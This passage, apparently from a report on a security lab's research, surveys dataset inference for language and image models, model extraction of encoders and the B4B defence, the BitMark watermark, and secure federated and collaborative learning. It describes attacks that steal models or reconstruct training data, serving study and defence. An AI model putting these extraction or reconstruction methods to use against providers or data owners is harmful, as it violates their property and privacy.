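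*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini, Jia and colleagues including Dziedzic and Papernot, showed that Min-K% Prob, one of the earlier attacks that had seemed to work, was detecting the age of articles rather than whether a model had trained on them. The attack uses the probabilities a model gives to the least likely words in a text. It had achieved an AUC of nearly 0.7 at separating Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the Pythia models had trained on, from newer ones. When Maini and colleagues compared training articles with held-out articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It returned to 0.7 when they compared the held-out older articles with the newer ones, even though the models had trained on neither group.

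Their alternative, dataset inference, adds up weak signals from many passages. They describe it with the example of a novelist who suspects that a company trained on her books:

1. The novelist provides passages from her published books (the suspect set) and similar passages that nobody else can have seen, such as unpublished drafts (the held-out set). An arbiter, for example a court's expert, splits each set into two parts.
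2. The arbiter runs the first part of each set through the model and computes 52 membership scores for every passage. Many of these overlap, and none is reliable alone.
3. A simple linear model learns which weighted mix of the scores best separates suspect passages from held-out ones. This is necessary because an attack that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
4. The arbiter applies this mix to the second parts and uses a t-test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

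The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the company had not used the books. Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with text from all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 passages, p was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part that the model had trained on, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. There were no false positives when they compared held-out text with other held-out text.

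A threshold of 0.1 looks too lax for a lawsuit, since it seems to allow one false accusation in ten. The procedure is stricter than that. Maini and colleagues ran it with ten random splits and combined the ten p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

Ten results of 0.1 give a combined value of 0.65. To get below 0.1, the ten results have to average about 0.01.

The arbiter also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies often don't release. Two later papers try to do without them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's ordinary output, but can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect set. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the tester trains the model further on part of the suspect data and measures how much its output changes, since the change is larger for data it was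 already trained on.

### Image generators

In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) adapted dataset inference to diffusion models. They first checked how well existing attacks identify individual training images. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best attack on any of eight models identified 5.6 per cent of the training images, and most attacks did about as well as guessing.

Their method, CDI, combines these attacks with three new signals. One signal measures how well the model restores the parts of an image that influence it most after they are replaced with noise. The model restores these parts better in images it was trained on. CDI's threshold of p < 0.01 is stricter than the one used for language models.

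The number of images needed depended heavily on the model. The lowest was 70, for a model trained on COCO, a collection with 80,000 training images. For models trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million, the test needed 300 to 6,000. Dubiński and colleagues report that larger training sets make the test harder, and commercial image generators train on far more than ImageNet. The data owner also needs as many unpublished images as published ones, so 70 is a low estimate for an individual artist.

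On some models, CDI still worked when more than half of the suspect images had not been in the training data, as might happen if a developer filtered them. Collections with no images in the training data gave an average p-value of about 0.4. Koltermann (2025) wrote in CISPA's press release, *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used*, that the technique can prove whether specific images were used. That claim goes too far, because CDI tests a collection, and the paper starts from the premise that no one can reliably tell whether a single image was used to train a large diffusion model.

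Training images are easier to identify for image autoregressive models than for diffusion models. Image autoregressive models produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) identified 94.6 per cent of the training images of the largest one, VAR-d30, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best figure for a diffusion model in their comparison was 6.4 per cent. Dataset inference needed four suspect images for VAR-d30 and at least 200 for the diffusion models. It needed 2,000 for MAR-B, a much smaller autoregressive model that uses a diffusion component to produce each piece.

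These comparisons use a different attack for each type of model, so some of the gap could come from better attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran one simple attack on both types. It did better than guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models, which suggests that the difference is real. Leakage also rose steeply from the smaller autoregressive models to the larger ones.

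They also got VAR-d30 to reproduce 698 training images almost exactly. Earlier researchers had extracted 50 images from diffusion models after generating 175 million. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Kowalczuk and colleagues' method required access to the training images. They used the images to choose promising candidates, then gave the model the beginning of each one to complete.

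### When the two sets differ

Dataset inference tests for any difference between the suspect set and the held-out set, and training is only one possible cause. A novelist's published chapters are more polished than her drafts, so a language model may give them higher probabilities even if it has seen neither, just as models handled older Wikipedia articles differently from newer ones. More data makes this worse, because with enough passages even a slight difference in style gives a tiny p-value. The experiments on the Pile do not address the problem, because their held-out text came from the same sources as the training text. Maini and colleagues say the method is valid only if the two sets are alike in this way, and they suggest drafts as a source of held-out text.

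*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general objection. To convince a court, a data owner has to show that the test rarely gives a false alarm, meaning that it rarely flags a model that was not trained on the owner's data. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require similar models trained without that data. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model costs too much, so the rate remains unknown. Two of the paper's co-authors, Kamath and Tramèr, had also criticised the use of "public" pretraining data.

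Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. The data's owner can extract the data from the model, watermark the data before publication, or plant random strings in the data. With a planted string, the owner can check whether the model ranks it above other strings that the same random process could have produced. If the model was not trained on the string, its rank is random, so the false-alarm rate is known exactly. But the owner has to plant the strings before the developer collects the data, so this method does not work for models that already exist.

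### Natural identifiers

In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) noticed that much data already contains such strings. Programmers publish hashes, random-looking codes computed from a file by a fixed formula. Web pages also contain shortened links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone who knows the format can generate as many new examples as they like, each as likely to have appeared as the published one.

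For every identifier in the suspect set, Rossi and colleagues generate 127 alternatives. They compute several membership scores for all 128 strings and rank them by how likely each is to come from the training data. If the model was not trained on the real identifiers, their ranks should be evenly spread, and a statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With 100 identifiers per set and a threshold of p < 0.01, they correctly identified all 31 combinations of training data and model that they tried, using three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. None of the seven checks with unseen data gave a false alarm, and the lowest p-value among them was 0.066.

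Seven checks alone could not establish a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The stronger argument is that the strings are random, which answers Zhang and colleagues' objection for data that contains them. The argument depends on copying the original strings' format exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that did not match the originals, for example in capitalisation, they got false alarms.

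On text from the programming forum Stack Exchange, none of the six individual membership scores worked with Pythia 12B. All six were at least as close to guessing on the training strings as on strings the model had never seen, yet the combined test gave p = 0.0001. Combining scores can detect patterns that no single score reveals, but it can also detect a small mistake in how the alternatives were generated. The seven checks include unseen data from GitHub and from the Pile as a whole, but no separate set from Stack Exchange that would show which explanation is right.

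A positive result also does not show where the model got the string. The same hash may appear on many websites, so a developer could have collected it without using the owner's copy. Most novels and photographs also contain no such codes. Rossi and colleagues extended the method to school maths problems by changing the numbers and recalculating the answers to create equally plausible alternatives. After they trained Pythia 1B on 100 of these problems, the test detected the training with p below 0.00001. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a novel, the case Maini and colleagues started from.

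The same strings can be used to check a model's privacy budget after training. Under differential privacy, the chance of picking the real identifier out of c candidates is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

With two candidates, this is the ceiling that the scores in the lab's 2026 benchmark exceeded. If an auditor finds the real strings more often than the stated ε allows, the training did not meet its privacy guarantee. Rossi and colleagues tried this on Pythia models they had trained with DP-SGD on 197 identifiers, and found that 8 or 32 candidates gave more informative results than two when ε was large. The smallest ε they tested was 5, so their results do not explain the benchmark's high scores at ε = 0.1, although the method would be a natural way to investigate them.

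## How does the lab protect models from theft and joint training from attack?

Many companies sell access to a model through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns answers. A customer can send thousands of inputs, record the answers and train a second model to reproduce them. This is called model extraction. Boenisch told Koltermann (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of the European Hackathon Championship*, that contestants at the lab's hackathons have to try it on a model the organisers built.

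### Why encoders are easy to copy

A classifier returns a label or at most a few probabilities, while an encoder returns a long list of numbers. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The encoders in the founders' main experiments return 2,048 numbers per picture, which take up about 65,000 bits in the usual format, though much of that is redundant.

While Dziedzic was still in Toronto, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) copied the same model twice, once from its labels and once from its full lists of numbers, in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. On CIFAR10, the copy made from labels reached 66.9 per cent accuracy and the copy made from the lists reached 75.5, against 79.0 for the original. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the copy made from labels reached 38.1 per cent and the copy made from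 the lists 69.6.

They also copied an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. With 200,000 queries, the copy scored 90.5 per cent at recognising items of clothing, compared with 91.9 for the original. The gap was larger on harder tasks such as CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. Even with 250,000 queries, the copy scored 57.0 per cent there, compared with 71.5 for the original.

Dziedzic and colleagues examined five defences designed for classifiers and found none that they could apply to encoders unchanged. Some need labels, which encoders do not have. Others look for unusual queries, but an encoder's customers may send almost any kind of picture. Adding the same random noise to every answer lowered a stolen copy's accuracy by up to 10 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy for honest users by 1 to 2 per cent.

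Watermarking looked like the most promising defense. The lab trained an encoder so that its outputs showed whether a picture had been rotated by more or less than 180 degrees. Copies of the encoder had the same property, while the outputs of an independently trained encoder predicted the rotation no better than chance. However, the owner has to add the watermark during training, and a thief who guessed the chosen feature might be able to remove it.

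CISPA says Stealix, a 2025 method that relies on an image generator, makes copying models more feasible in restricted settings. Whether it works depends on how good the generator is and what kind of images are involved.

### Training data as proof of theft

Dataset inference, which the lab later used to identify training data, also has a use against thieves. An encoder treats pictures it was trained on slightly differently from new ones, and a copy inherits some of this difference even if the thief never saw those pictures. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, turned this into a test for a trusted arbiter, such as a law-enforcement agency:

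1. The arbiter splits the owner's training pictures into two parts and gets the suspect encoder's outputs for both, and for similar pictures that the owner never used.
2. A statistical model learns which outputs are typical for the first part.
3. The arbiter checks whether the second part fits this pattern better than the unused pictures do. If the difference is too large to be chance (p below 0.05), the encoder counts as stolen.

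In the main experiment, every copy had a p-value of 0.04 or lower, which was below the threshold. All six independently trained encoders were above it, the lowest at 0.075. The researchers could still detect copies after shuffling or rescaling the copies' outputs, as a thief might do to hide the theft.

Detection was less consistent when the number of queries varied. With CIFAR10 images as queries, the test detected copies of the ImageNet encoder made with 10,000 and 50,000 queries but missed those made with 30,000 and 40,000. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that detection improves as copies get better, but this is only a broad trend in these figures. They acknowledge that the test can miss a copy or flag an innocent developer's model.

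The test also assumes that the accused did not train on the owner's data. Two companies that collect pictures from the web will often collect many of the same ones, so a positive result could reflect shared data instead of copying. The method therefore suits an owner with a private collection, who must show it to the arbiter. The arbiter also needs access to the suspect encoder.

### Making theft expensive while it happens

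*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) tries to stop theft during the querying, because proving it afterwards does not undo it. The defence relies on customers and thieves needing different outputs from the encoder. A customer building a clothing classifier sends pictures of clothes, for which the encoder's outputs lie close together, while a thief copying the whole encoder needs outputs from across the whole output space.

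B4B divides the space of possible outputs into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and records which ones each account has reached. As an account's coverage grows, B4B adds more random noise to its answers. If c is the fraction of buckets reached, the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

The provider chooses the three constants. In the main experiment λ was 0.000001, α was 1 and β was 0.8, so the noise reaches 1 at 80 per cent coverage. By this formula, the noise is only about 0.0002 at 30 per cent coverage and 0.006 at 50 per cent. Noise of around 0.5 makes the answers useless for the tasks in the experiment. Those tasks filled less than 30 per cent of the buckets after 50,000 queries, whereas 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures filled about 80 per cent.

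A thief could try to stay under the limit by opening several accounts. B4B therefore changes each account's outputs differently, for example by shuffling the numbers or applying a random linear transformation. An honest user's classifier learns just as well from the changed numbers, but the thief has to send some of the same pictures from each account to work out how the outputs correspond.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of an honest user's classifier or one built on the thief's copy. LAION is a very large collection of web images.

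| User and queries | CIFAR10, no defence | CIFAR10, B4B | Clothing, no defence | Clothing, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 90.4 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet pictures | 65.2 | 35.7 | 88.5 | 70.0 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet pictures | 68.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 69.6 |
| Thief, 100,000 LAION pictures | 64.9 | 41.0 | 84.5 | 72.9 |

Honest users lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every task. Thieves' copies lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR10, where random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, but they were still fairly good at recognising clothes.

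The thief's CIFAR10 score rose from 12.0 to 39.6 with two accounts making 50,000 ImageNet queries each. It fell to 26.6 with six accounts sharing about 100,000 queries, because the thief used so many of them to match the accounts. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that more accounts make theft impractical. But they kept the total at about 100,000 queries and used 10,000 per account for matching, so a thief who can make more queries might still succeed.

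B4B protects an encoder's general usefulness, but a thief who wants to copy it for only one task may also escape notice. In the Toronto experiments on the same kind of encoder, 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures were enough to make a copy that scored 75.7 per cent on CIFAR10. B4B would treat these queries like an ordinary customer's and add almost no noise.

B4B may also penalise an honest customer with varied needs, such as a company making a large photo archive searchable. The provider can set a stricter limit by lowering β, but when Dubiński and colleagues lowered it from 80 to 30 per cent, the honest user's CIFAR10 accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent. They tuned B4B for two image encoders, SimSiam and DINO, and say that choosing the settings is hard to automate.

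### Distillation and marked outputs

Developers usually call training a language model on another model's answers "distillation". They often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models in this way.

B4B would be hard to apply to a chatbot. Adding noise to a sentence or shuffling its words would spoil it for honest users. Ordinary customers also ask about many different topics, so a wide range of queries is weak evidence of theft. A provider can still mark its outputs, in the hope that a model trained on them will reproduce the mark.

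The lab has tested this idea with images. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for Infinity, an autoregressive model that generates an image as a long string of bits, starting with a coarse version and adding detail. The watermark is mainly meant to help developers keep their own models' images out of future training data, because repeated training on generated images makes models worse.

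The owner secretly divides all short bit sequences of a certain length into a green list and a red list. Before Infinity picks each bit, BitMark checks which value would complete a green sequence and raises that value's score by a small amount, δ. At δ = 2, the setting in most of the tests, a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 takes the green value 88 per cent of the time. If the green value had a 1 per cent chance, that chance rises to only 7 per cent. BitMark therefore mostly changes bits for which neither value was much more likely, and standard measures of image quality did not get worse.

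To check a picture, the owner converts it back into bits and counts the green sequences. If T is the number of sequences, C the number of green ones and γ the share expected without a watermark (one half), the score is

z = (C − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In one test, marked pictures averaged 57.6 per cent green sequences and scored 87.8, while unmarked ones scored 0.2. If the bits of an unmarked picture behaved like independent coin tosses, as the formula assumes, a threshold of 2.3 would give 1 per cent false alarms. Kerner and colleagues report a threshold of 6.8 for that rate in a test on attacked pictures, so an owner should set the threshold by measuring real pictures.

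The mark has to be in the bits rather than in the tokens, which are larger units made of bits, because tokens rarely survive re-encoding. When a picture is turned back into Infinity's code, about 77 per cent of the bits match the originals, but only 2.4 per cent of the tokens do.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, BitMark was still detectable in every picture after heavy JPEG compression and in 98.8 per cent after random cropping. It was detectable in 89 per cent after an attack that repeatedly repaints parts of the image, which took more than 12 minutes per picture. Rotation is its main weakness. Detection was 99.9 per cent for random rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, but fell to 70 per cent for up to 40 degrees and 20 per cent for up to 180. The owner could straighten pictures before checking them.

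The mark also passed to other models fine-tuned on 1,000 marked pictures. The test recognised 99.7 per cent of the pictures produced by a second Infinity model and 98.9 per cent of those produced by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different kind of model. These results are strong, but the case was easy because every picture in the fine-tuning set carried the mark. A rival would probably mix marked pictures with many others, and the experiment does not show how much that would weaken the signal. Even a clear signal would prove only that the training data included marked pictures, which the rival might have collected from websites where paying customers had posted them.

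### What a dishonest server can see

In collaborative learning, the threat comes from other participants or from whoever coordinates them. In federated learning, the best-known form, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. Companies have often presented the method as private because the raw data stays with the participants.

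*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server could reconstruct participants' data exactly from the changes they sent. When a participant trained on 100 examples at a time, the server recovered more than half of the ImageNet pictures and more than 65 per cent of the film reviews. The finding applies to the standard set-up, in which the server controls the shared model and sees each participant's changes separately.

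### Asking other hospitals without showing them the patient

Institutions can share predictions instead of training a model together, as *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, including Dziedzic, 2021) proposes. In its example, a hospital that is unsure about a scan encrypts it and sends it to other hospitals, whose models classify it without decrypting it. Each hospital's vote is then split into two random-looking numbers, one for the asking hospital and one for a "privacy guardian". The guardian adds up its numbers and mixes in noise, as in PATE. A further encrypted calculation combines this total with the asking hospital's and reveals to that hospital only the winning diagnosis. The hospital can then add the scan and its new label to its training data.

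Encryption hides the scan and the individual votes, while the noise limits what the winning label can reveal about other hospitals' patients. The hospitals can also use different kinds of models, which ordinary federated learning does not allow.

With 50 simulated participants, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose by 4.1 percentage points. But the privacy budget was ε = 20, which lets one record multiply the probability of a result by almost 500 million, so the formal guarantee was close to meaningless. With 250 participants on SVHN, accuracy rose by 1.9 points under a much stricter budget of ε = 2. More participants make it easier to hide each vote. In another SVHN test, going from 150 to 400 participants raised the accuracy gain from 0.6 to 3.9 points and lowered ε from 3.5 to 1.9.

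Few hospital networks have that many members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues would prefer the method to work with fewer than 50 participants, and suggest that each could split its data and train several voting models. Encryption also made predictions 100 to 1,000 times slower. The method relies on everyone following the rules, and on a guardian not conspiring with any participant.

### Training without a server

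Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues drop that assumption in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023), a project Dziedzic led while still in Toronto. In each round, the participants choose a random committee to do the server's work. Every participant splits its changes to the model into pieces and sends one piece to each committee member. No member can read the changes from its own piece, but together the committee can calculate the combined result. The committee must be large enough that honest members are almost certain to form a majority. Most of the tests used 46 members, and 60 would be enough if a tenth of the honest ones dropped out.

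Secrecy makes sabotage easier because nobody can inspect a participant's changes. The system therefore uses existing methods to limit bad contributions. In one, RSA (robust stochastic aggregation, unrelated to the encryption standard), each participant sends only +1 or −1 for every number in the model, so nobody can push any number further than anyone else. The committee can check that each hidden value is one of these two without learning which.

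With 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 parameters, combining the participants' changes with RSA took about 46 seconds of computing time per round. Training typically needs at least 1,000 rounds, so this step alone would take about 13 hours. In a comparison with 50 participants, 10 of them malicious, two other methods were slower per round but needed far fewer rounds and produced more accurate models.

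Franzese and colleagues point out that the finished model can still leak training data, because the system does not include differential privacy. CaPC adds noise to provide differential privacy, but it does not protect against participants who break the rules.

### The plan to start from open models

According to his CISPA profile, Dziedzic wants to add privacy guarantees to open foundation models. His plan to start joint training from such models could also solve a problem of scale. Franzese and colleagues tested models with up to a million parameters, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. But participants could train only LoRA matrices. The ones the lab used to adapt Pythia 1B contain about a million parameters, so a committee could plausibly combine changes to them. It is unclear whether the protections against sabotage would work as well on LoRA matrices, since the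 2023 experiments used small image classifiers. As with the lab's other adaptation methods, the open model's pretraining data would usually stay unprotected.
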